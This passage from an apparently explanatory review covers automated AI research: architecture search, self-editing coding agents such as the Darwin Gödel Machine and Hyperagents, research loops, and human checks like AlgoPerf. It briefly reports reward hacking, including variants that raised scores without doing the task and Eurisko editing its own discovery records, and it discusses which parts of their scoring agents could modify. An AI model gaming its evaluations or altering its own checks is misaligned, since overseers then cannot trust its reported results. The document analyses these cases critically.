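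Among the 105 designs, a high benchmark score at 20 million weights did not predict a high score at 340 million. The ten designs with the largest leads over Gated DeltaNet at 20 million weights led it by an average of 1.35 points at 340 million, the same as the average for all 105. HyenaMAFR, the best published design at 20 million, beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points, or 143 questions, but its lead at 340 million was 1.28 points. The best design at 340 million led by 2.48 points at that size but by only 0.43 at 20 million.

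Loss was a better guide. The ten designs with the lowest loss at 20 million weights had an average loss of 3.425 at 340 million, compared with 3.448 for the ten with the highest. The list contains only designs that passed the second stage, so it can't be used to judge how well the first stage removed bad ones.

### The five finalists at 1.3 billion weights

Liu, Nan and colleagues trained five finalists and three human-designed architectures at larger scale. The table gives their average accuracy on eight benchmarks used during development and their perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

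| Design | Accuracy, 340 million (%) | Accuracy, 1.3 billion (%) | WikiText perplexity, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 46.54 | 55.76 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.32 | 55.09 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84 | 56.47 | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 48.51 | 56.62 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 48.34 | 56.44 | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 48.29 | 57.28 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 48.24 | 56.59 | 16.65 |
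| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 48.18 | 55.74 | 16.26 |

The finalists' average lead over DeltaNet fell from 1.77 points at 340 million weights to 0.77 at 1.3 billion. Their average lead over Mamba2, a stronger baseline, fell from 0.47 points to 0.07.

On benchmarks that the search had not used, the five led DeltaNet by only 0.29 points on average, and PathGateFusionNet scored below it. Selection bias would cause such a drop in their lead. Scores on these benchmarks may also depend less on architecture, so the drop is not an exact measure of overfitting.

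The results have no error bars, so leads this small are hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu reports that for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent. An average over several benchmarks should vary less. But all five leads are measured against the same DeltaNet score, so if chance lowered that score, all five would look larger.

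The older designs show how easily such averages change. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.78 points at 340 million weights but lost by 0.67 at 1.3 billion, mainly because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ also accounted for more than half of the finalists' lead over DeltaNet at 340 million weights.

Liu, Nan and colleagues reply that the gains are real and do not come from overfitting. Their best evidence is perplexity on WikiText, where all five finalists beat all three older designs, although HierGateNet did so by only 0.01. The positive average on new benchmarks also supports their claim.

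They ran the search twice more, with 120 results each time, and the best scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. The search can therefore repeatedly raise its own score, a third of which comes from the judge. They also report that modified versions of three other linear models gained 0.35, 0.14 and 2.05 points at 340 million weights. The largest gain went to GLA, the weakest of the three, which Allen-Zhu had brought level with Mamba2 by adding short convolutions. Training DeltaNet, Mamba2 and the finalists several times each would do more than either test to settle whether the remaining lead is real.

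### A team of sixteen agents

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tested far fewer designs but trained each for much longer. The October study used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra as agents and gave each a guide to a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or the design of computer memory. Each agent kept private notes and could read everyone's results. A selection rule favoured agents whose recent ideas had worked and gave a bonus to those that had had few turns. Two reviewers examined each proposal before another agent wrote the code.

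The team had 80 turns and trained 63 designs. Each had about 150 million weights and trained on up to 15 billion tokens. Training each one took roughly a hundred times the computing that ASI-ARCH used on each small model. Designs that needed more computing per token trained on fewer tokens, so all used about the same amount of computing. The team started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent design by people. Like Primer, it applies short convolutions to queries, keys and values, but over four tokens instead of three.

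The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the usual matrix memory. The vector contributes the same information to every query, while the matrix's contribution depends on the query. Suppose the vector contributes 2 and the matrix 1 to a prediction, the correct value is 7, and each update removes half of the remaining error. The vector is updated first, so its contribution rises from 2 to 4, and the matrix's then rises from 1 to 2. If the matrix were updated first, both contributions would end at 3. The new prediction is 6 either way, but updating the vector first stores more of the information in the vector. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved language modelling but lowered the other scores, and another agent then reversed the order.

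The search scored models on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval (finding a fact hidden in a long text). To save time, its retrieval test gave the model the first token of the answer. At each later step, the test supplied the correct answer so far and checked whether the model's top choice matched the next token. In the full test, the model had to write the answer itself.

| Test at 150 million weights (%) | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
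|---|---|---|
| All retrieval, quick test | 28.91 | 50.00 |
| All retrieval, full test | 25.79 | 29.76 |
| Simplest retrieval task, 4,000 tokens, quick test | 25.00 | 98.44 |
| Simplest retrieval task, 4,000 tokens, full test | 19.20 | 1.00 |
| Common-sense reasoning, quick test | 44.48 | 44.63 |
| Common-sense reasoning, full test | 43.60 | 43.29 |

The 21-point gain in the search thus shrank to 4 points in the full test. On the simplest task, the new model could apparently continue an answer but hardly ever begin one. Retrieval also made up about three-quarters of the winner's overall search score, judging by the published scores of the four models compared.

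Including retrieval in the search score was still worthwhile. When Liu, An and colleagues ran a search scored on language modelling alone, the resulting design had better perplexity on one of two text collections but did worse on the other collection, on common-sense reasoning and on full retrieval.

They also used the search score to compare ways of organizing the team. The full team's best design scored 1.04. The best score was 0.54 without the guides to different fields, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 with equal turns for all agents. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck may explain part of the differences. A design could also score well by exploiting the quick retrieval test.

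At 1.3 billion weights, the new design had the best average in every category and no longer collapsed on the simplest task. It beat the best of three human designs by 0.63 points in common-sense reasoning, 0.43 in synthetic retrieval and 0.24 in retrieval from real documents. WikiText perplexity fell from 16.05 to 15.74. The researchers trained each model with one random seed, at the scale where Allen-Zhu found swings of 2 to 4 per cent. The small lead in synthetic retrieval also averages large gains and losses. With texts of about 4,000 tokens, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 by 31.6 points on one task and lost by 15 on another.

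## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

The agents in ASI-ARCH and the team of sixteen searched for better language models but did not change their own programs, which people had written. Other agents do edit their own programs. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and controls what happens to its output. Because a coding agent is built to change code, it can edit its own scaffold like any other program. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that scaffold changes are usually quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the model's weights.

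Self-editing agents have more than doubled their scores on programming tests. It is less certain how much of this gain comes from better agents making better edits, because an unchanging agent that edits copies of itself also makes considerable progress.

### An archive of working agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a test on programming tasks. Their system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

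1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's tests and proposes one general improvement, worded as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

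The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it. This weighting lets the system build on lower-scoring agents. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

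Self-editing often went wrong, and only 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code. Eurisko did worse, as its changes to its own control loop always caused bugs. The successful edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. Agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing a single passage. They also began to make several attempts at a task and to use a language model to choose the best one. Extra attempts take extra computing, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the original.

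The agents could edit their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model, the rules of the archive, the choice of parents or the instructions for proposing improvements. The paper's description of the method limits self-modification to the agent's own code, but its ethics statement also lists "evaluation harnesses". Some variants raised a score without doing the intended task, according to the essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

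### What self-modification added

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The original agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks that the search also used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on the 50 tasks. Those tasks were no easier for the original agent, which suggests that selection bias caused much of the difference. The SWE-bench result has a similar weakness, since the tasks used for the final score were also used in selecting the agent. The model that proposed improvements also received the hidden tests for the tasks it analysed, although Zhang and colleagues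 read the agents' changes and found no memorized answers.

Tests on other models and tasks gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The search on Polyglot had used o3-mini for testing. When the agent it produced ran on two versions of Claude instead, it beat the original agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points.

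To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions without some of them.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, search tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

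When the original agent made every edit, the search achieved about three-fifths of the full system's gains, so self-modification accounts for at most the remaining two-fifths. Self-modification also helped only when the system varied which agents it chose to edit. When the system always edited its best agent, self-modification did about as well as the unchanging editor. Without an archive, the system made almost no progress.

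The comparison held the number of rounds equal, but not the cost. One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run with the unchanging editor. Part of the difference comes from testing. An agent that could not edit code failed after ten tasks, while testing a working one on 60 tasks cost about $350. Of 80 new agents, about 41 worked in the full system and 26 with the unchanging editor, so the full system had more candidates to choose from. Producing more working agents may itself be a benefit of self-modification, but a fair test would give the run with the unchanging editor another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues report that its progress had tapered off, so the extra money might not have closed the gap.

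The gains on Polyglot were repeatable. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks is also good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing agents' scores with the best results their descendants later achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. For SICA, another self-improving coding agent, it was 0.44.

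Their own system judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose two agents have two children each, and every agent has attempted ten tasks.

| Agent | Solved by the agent | Solved by its children | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 4 and 3 of 10 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
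| B | 4 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be almost three times as likely to choose A as B, because A has the better score and both have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B because B's edits have produced better agents. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results of the agent's clade make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent still has a chance of being picked.

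In the finished searches, clade scores correlated with the descendants' best results at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues calculated each clade score without the branch that contained the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

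The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates its tests differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gives each new agent a whole batch of tasks even if it fails the first nine. After every task, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either tests an existing agent again or creates another. It creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each.

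Wang and colleagues gave all three systems 800 tests and the same starting agent.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The new system solves two more of 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference that could easily be luck. The saving in time is much larger, but it is only partly due to clade scores. The new system also starts the next job as soon as a processor is free, so fewer processors sit idle.

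A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 related tasks that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system using the same language model. The gain over the starting agent shrank from 8.2 points to 5.3 on the new tasks, and the agent solved one more task than SWE-agent.

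The paper also proves that a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it had access to the eventual performance of the best agent in each clade. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every edit uses one unit of it. In practice, the system has only an average of past results, which predicts the best future result imperfectly, so the guarantee does not apply.

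### An improvement procedure that agents can edit

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for finding improvements, and those instructions were about programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system edit these instructions too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a single instruction, to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

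On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, reaching 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The researchers then used two tasks that require different skills from editing code. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's movements during training. The agent wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, but in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each figure is the median of five runs on test tasks that the search did not use.

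| Version | Paper decisions (% correct) | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 71 | 0.372 |

The full system clearly beat the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but the full system needed no hand adaptation. On the robot task, hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often only made it stand tall.

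The rise from 0 to 71 per cent exaggerates how much hyperagents learned about research papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Random guessing would get about half of the decisions right, so learning the format alone could have produced about 50 of the 71 points. An existing reviewing agent written by people scored 63 per cent.

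The strongest evidence for better self-improvement comes from a transfer test. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents and allowed 50 rounds of edits to the task agent.

| Parts taken from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds (points) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
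| Task agent only | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had produced a better way of making changes. Some meta agents had written code to track scores across generations. Others kept notes on what had worked, and one recorded that an edit had over-corrected a harsh reviewer, which now accepted 94 per cent of papers. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine transferred no such benefit. As before, the starting agents scored about zero because they answered in the wrong format, so part of the 62 points reflects learning the format.

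The advantage nearly disappeared in longer runs. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 64 per cent and those starting from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred agents had a head start, but the experiment does not show that they could reach a higher level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains are harder to make at higher scores. They say the results are consistent with compounding but do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

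Hyperagents could not edit the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also could not change how the system chose parents. The meta agent could change how it looked for improvements, but the fixed evaluator and tasks still determined whether a change counted as an improvement.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar arrangement to learned optimizers. These optimizers use a trained network to steer an evolutionary search, whereas VeLO updates a network's weights. A task agent edits the optimizer's code, and a hyper agent edits the instructions of both agents. Yu and colleagues report that after 100 rounds the system had found optimizers that beat human designs on three kinds of problem. The new optimizers did not train the language model behind the agents, so the loop could improve the agents'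 instructions but not the model itself.

### After the first improvement

A large first gain can come from fixing one obvious fault, such as a missing output format. Later rounds have to find smaller improvements, which are harder to distinguish from noise. *Self-Improving Harness Is an Experiment Design Problem* describes this difficulty in using one language model to improve the scaffold of another on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The first model could propose a useful one-time change, but it was hard to get changes to build on one another without human supervision.

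The early experiments used only four or five tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time, its score on five tasks has a standard error of about 22 points. Even with 14 tasks, the error is 13 points unless the experimenter repeats the runs, as the author later did. A 5-point improvement is then almost impossible to distinguish from noise. The loop may accept harmful changes and reject good ones, and progress can appear to stop after the first large gain even though useful changes remain.

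An agent may also have less left to gain as it improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes HarnessX, a system that evolves scaffolds. It improved results by an average of 14.5 per cent across five benchmarks, with the largest gains where the original agent was weakest. If the same pattern holds within a single run, each improvement makes the next one smaller, and loop gain falls below 1. The reported gains are also on the tasks used for the search, so they may be smaller on new ones.

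Changing the model's weights can raise the limit. The same essay reports that SIA, a system that can edit its scaffold or train its model, reached 50 per cent on a legal classification task with scaffold edits alone and 70 per cent when it also trained the model. But both kinds of change relied on one fixed evaluator, so an error in it would have affected both.

### Loops with a fixed score

Improvement is easier to verify when the score is a direct measurement, such as a program's running time. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates and tests programs, works on such problems. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Anyone can check this result by working through the algebra.

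AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, by 23 per cent. Google uses the kernel to train Gemini, the family of language models on which AlphaEvolve runs, so the system has improved part of the process that produces its own successors. If the kernel took a twentieth of the training time, the speedup would shorten a whole run by just under 1 per cent. It would make the next Gemini model slightly cheaper to train, but no better at finding the next improvement. For loop gain to reach 1, AlphaEvolve would have to find a saving of the same size in the next round, in code that was already faster.

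In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much smaller loop. As *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes it, a language-model agent is allowed to edit one file, which contains the training code for a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and checks the model's score on validation text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old code. One graphics processor can run about 100 such experiments overnight.

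Karpathy's agent made about 700 attempts to improve the training code and kept about 20 changes. It scored each attempt on a five-minute run, which is only a proxy for longer training, and with 700 attempts some changes will score well by luck. The changes were therefore also tested outside the original search. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is a saving of 11 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent per change. They also helped on a model twice as deep.

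Autoresearch does not edit the agent that proposes changes, and the small model it trains is far too weak to replace that agent, so a faster training run does not lead to better proposals. In a similar experiment with five-minute runs, *research loops* compared random changes with changes proposed by agents based on different language models. Agents using GPT-5.5 proposed more effective changes than those using the older GPT-5.3-Codex. In that setting, better proposals came from a new model that a company had trained, not from the loop's own output.

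An agent can still get better at research by keeping notes. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) compared autoresearch agents that shared a memory across six machine-learning tasks with agents that had none. Each task allowed 40 attempts, with up to ten minutes of training per attempt. Memory helped on four tasks, made almost no difference on a small language model and worsened results on plant disease classification. One lesson that transferred was to enlarge a model before relaxing the measures against overfitting. These results are preliminary, but memory could raise loop gain, because what an agent learns in one experiment can improve its choice of the next.

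Jaiswal's robot experiments also show why the choice of score matters. One agent rewrote the reward for a simulated robot that had to insert a plug. A change that made the robot push deeper increased the reward but reduced both measures of successful insertion. A fixed score makes rounds easy to compare, but it helps only if it measures the intended result.

### Progress inside AI laboratories

AI companies run a much larger loop, in which their current models help build the next ones. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". The essay also describes an Anthropic project in which people chose the problem and wrote the criteria for success, and AI did the research largely by itself. The AI closed most of a gap on a benchmark, but the result did not transfer to Anthropic's production models.

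Statements like OpenAI's show that AI contributes to the work, but they don't show whether progress has sped up. Suppose people once added 8 points a year to an index of model capability and AI added 2. If each now adds 5, AI's contribution has more than doubled, but the index still rises by 10 points a year. This could happen if the remaining problems are harder and AI's help only offsets the added difficulty. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, because a company could release twice as many models that each improve half as much.

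The amount of code that AI writes is an equally indirect measure. If AI could make a fifth of a laboratory's code changes without human help, and every change would otherwise take the same amount of human time, the same staff could make a quarter more changes. AI may also save time on the remaining changes, for which a person might write anything from one sentence of guidance to most of the code. Even a large saving in programming time would do little for overall progress if researchers then had to wait for computing time to test their ideas. The trend in a capability index is therefore better evidence about acceleration, but it also depends on how much computing a laboratory adds each year. If computing grows quickly while the index rises at a steady rate, each unit of computing produces less progress, even with AI's help.

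## How people checked and limited these systems

In self-editing coding agents, a program keeps or rejects each change using tests that people choose. Most of the earlier systems divided the work similarly.

| System | Who set the objective? | Could it change its own scoring? | Can a person read the output? | Who approved its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Lenat | Yes, until he protected part of the code | Yes, as rules | Lenat |
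| Genetic and meta-genetic programming | Researchers | No | Only while programs stay small | Researchers, for experiments |
| Architecture search, including DARTS | Researchers | No | Yes, as a layout of layers | Researchers; companies, for products |
| Capture the Flag agents | Researchers | Only their training rewards, not match results | Rewards and settings, but not the networks | Researchers, for experiments |
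| Ten optimizers that trained one another | Researchers | No | No | Researchers, for experiments |
| VeLO and Celo2 | Researchers | No | Only the hand-written parts | Each user |
| Lion | Researchers | No | Yes, after people simplified it | Google, for production; other users for themselves |
| ASI-ARCH | Researchers | No | Yes, as code | Researchers, for experiments |
| Self-editing coding agents | Researchers | Not the evaluator, according to the published methods | Yes, as code | A program, using test scores |

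People set the objective in every case, partly because nobody had automated that step. In *Automated Deep Learning*, Dong, Kedziora and colleagues surveyed research on every stage of applying deep learning, from formulating the problem to maintaining the finished model. As of 2021, they marked automated problem formulation as unexplored.

Keeping the scoring out of a system's reach prevents cheating like that of Eurisko's H59, which edited the record of discoveries, but the score can still be a poor measure. DARTS, for example, filled its cells with skip connections without changing any scoring code. In most of these projects, the people who judged the results had also built the system and chosen its tests.

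### A checklist for architecture search

After several groups found that random search nearly matched many published methods, Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter made 14 recommendations in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*. They ask researchers to publish the code that trains the final network as well as the search code, because the training recipe often matters more than the architecture. They also advise publishing untidy code immediately, because code held back for cleanup often never appears.

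Most of Lindauer and Hutter's recommendations concern fair comparison. Two results on CIFAR-10 are comparable only if the methods used the same search space and training code. Researchers should also repeat each search with different random seeds, show how accuracy rises with computing time, and test which parts of a method produce its gains. Few groups have the computing power to do all this, so Lindauer and Hutter also recommend using tables of known results, such as NAS-Bench-201. But these tables cover only small search spaces, and weight-sharing methods still have to train their shared weights.

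The checklist also asks for the full cost of a result. If researchers run k searches, validate the winner of each and then train the best one, the cost is

k × (T_search + T_valid) + T_final

Four searches of one GPU-day each, half a day to validate each winner, and a day and a half of final training add up to 7.5 GPU-days. A paper that counted only one search would report one GPU-day. Lindauer and Hutter would also count the time spent tuning the search method for a new dataset, because people who tune the search by hand have only replaced the manual work of designing networks with other manual work.

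A method could meet all 14 recommendations and still work on very few problems. Even after more than 300 papers had followed Zoph and Le's, researchers were still testing mainly on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, the two datasets Zoph and Le had used. The checklist also relies on researchers to report their own work honestly, and nobody has to rerun the experiments.

### AlgoPerf's rules against hidden tuning

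In AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, the organizers run the code themselves. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out the original rules. Entrants write four functions to set up the optimizer, update the weights, select training data and choose how many examples to process at once. The organizers provide the networks, the data and identical machines, and measure how long each entry takes to reach a target score on each task.

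An optimizer can look fast because someone spent weeks tuning it for the test, so the competition has two tracks that account for tuning differently. In the external-tuning track, entrants submit one range of settings for all tasks, and the organizers try five settings from it on each task, down from the 20 originally planned. In the self-tuning track, any tuning must happen during the timed run.

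An entry could get around these limits by recognizing the task from the shapes of the network's weight matrices, which are nearly unique to it, and then looking up settings that someone had worked out beforehand. The rules ban this, but they allow one default setting found by a compute-heavy search, because that setting has to work on every task. They also allow learned optimizers if the entrants disclose what they used for meta-training. Since no list of rules can cover every trick, a jury decides whether an entry violates the spirit of the competition.

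The organizers also prepared three variants of each task, with changes such as a different activation function, and planned to draw one at random after entrants could no longer change their code. An entry that did badly on the variant would lose its score on the original task. One version of Schedule-Free AdamW lost its score this way on a task of predicting molecular properties. It was fast enough on the original, but on the variant it took about five times as long as the fastest entry, which exceeded the limit of four times.

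To protect the targets from selection bias, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings of each of four standard optimizers on each task, retrained the best one 20 times and used the median result as the target. On one speech-recognition task, the winning trial had a word error rate of 11.40 per cent, but the median of the repeats was 11.62 per cent.

The scoring rewards reliability more than speed. If r is an entry's time divided by the fastest entry's time, its score on a task is

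(4 − r) / 3

or zero if it misses the target or r is above 4. The final score is the average over all tasks. An entry that is fastest on half of the tasks and fails the rest gets 0.50, while one that always takes twice as long as the fastest gets 0.67.

### What won

The first competition attracted 18 entries from 10 teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track. It was about 28 per cent faster on average than the baseline, a tuned version of NAdamW. Adam and its variants rescale each weight's update separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight main tasks but did well on most of the others.

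Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track and was the only entry there to beat the baseline, by about 8 per cent. It averages the weights during training instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, so users don't have to declare the length of a run in advance, which VeLO requires. No entry in either track reached the target on all eight tasks, and the average speed-ups count a missed target as one reached at the time limit.

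Scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. Leaving out the task variants would hardly have changed the rankings, so the organizers recommended dropping them, but they acknowledged that the variants may have discouraged people from submitting over-specialized entries.

In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) describe a newer round that compared 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching six targets. Lion, the only entry whose update rule came from an automated search, reached four and finished 11th. The round tested one implementation of Lion with one group of settings, so Lion might do better if tuned for each task.

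Two Muon entries finished sixth and tenth, with scores of 0.423 and 0.285, mostly because they were tuned differently. Different settings accounted for 0.109 of the gap, while the software framework and more efficient code accounted for about 0.03.

In a separate experiment, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers and measured speed relative to the time limit, where 1 means reaching the target exactly at the limit. Muon was faster than NAdamW when each was tuned separately for every task, averaging 1.97 against 1.51, but slightly slower when each had to use one setting for all tasks, averaging 0.93 against 0.99.

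### Looking inside learned optimizers

Independent tests measure how well an optimizer works on the chosen tasks, but to predict what it will do elsewhere, people need to know how it works. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained recurrent networks as optimizers on four small problems, including linear regression and classifying handwritten digits. Each network received only the gradient. All four beat momentum, Adam and a similar hand-written rule, even though the researchers had picked the settings of these rules from 2,500 candidates.

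To see what an optimizer was doing, the researchers held its memory fixed, fed in different gradients and plotted the resulting step. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum moves the line up or down, and clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends. The learned optimizers' plots showed both patterns.

The researchers then looked for states in which the memory stays the same as long as the gradient does. Close to such a state, a complicated network behaves almost like a simple linear formula. In these optimizers, the formula was the one for momentum:

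new v = βv + αg

Here v is the stored momentum, g the gradient and α a learning rate. With β = 0.9, about 35 per cent of a gradient's influence remains after ten steps. Some of the learned optimizers had exactly the best hand-tuned value of β and performed as well as hand-tuned momentum.

On two of the problems, the memory kept changing even when the gradient was zero, and the slope of the plot changed with it. The optimizer had learned a step-size schedule that depended only on time. Large gradients also moved the memory into states with a flatter slope, which made the steps smaller. Some hand-written optimizers have a similar effect, but the networks produced it in a new way.

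The digit optimizer used different learning rates for different layers, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not tell whether it was responding to the layers themselves or to something that varied with them. They also could not explain how the mechanisms work together as a whole. Each optimizer they studied had been trained on a single small problem, whereas VeLO has a much larger network and many more inputs.

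Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, tried to replace the network with a formula. They recorded the gradients that a learned optimizer received and the steps it took, then used genetic programming to find a formula that reproduced the steps. One result was

step = 0.013 × e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) × [erfc(sinh(g_t) + Σ c_i tanh(g_{t−i})) − 1]

where t is the step number, g_t the current gradient, and the sum runs over the latest 20 gradients with fixed weights c_i.

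The part before the brackets is a falling step size. For large t, it shrinks by a factor of about 6.8 each time t grows tenfold. The sum works like momentum, and tanh keeps any one past gradient from dominating it. Since erfc always lies between 0 and 2, the expression in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so no step at t = 10 can be larger than about 0.001, whatever the gradients are.

That guarantee applies to the formula but not to the network it imitates. The formula approximates the network on the kinds of runs the researchers recorded, and the network may behave differently on other kinds of runs. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the formula itself. Zheng and colleagues did this with further tuning, and report that the resulting optimizer beat hand-designed ones on a network with 58 million weights.

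### Review, trial and rollback

A ranking can also credit the wrong idea. AdEMAMix, which came second in the 2026 AlgoPerf results, adds a long memory of past gradients to AdamW's short one and phases it in gradually. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the entry was set to phase in the long memory across 500,000 steps, although the runs lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The long memory therefore had almost no effect, and the runner-up was effectively a well-tuned AdamW.

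Another entry did use the long memory and came 12th. It would have come second if every target had been 10 per cent easier, so its low rank depended heavily on where people set the targets.

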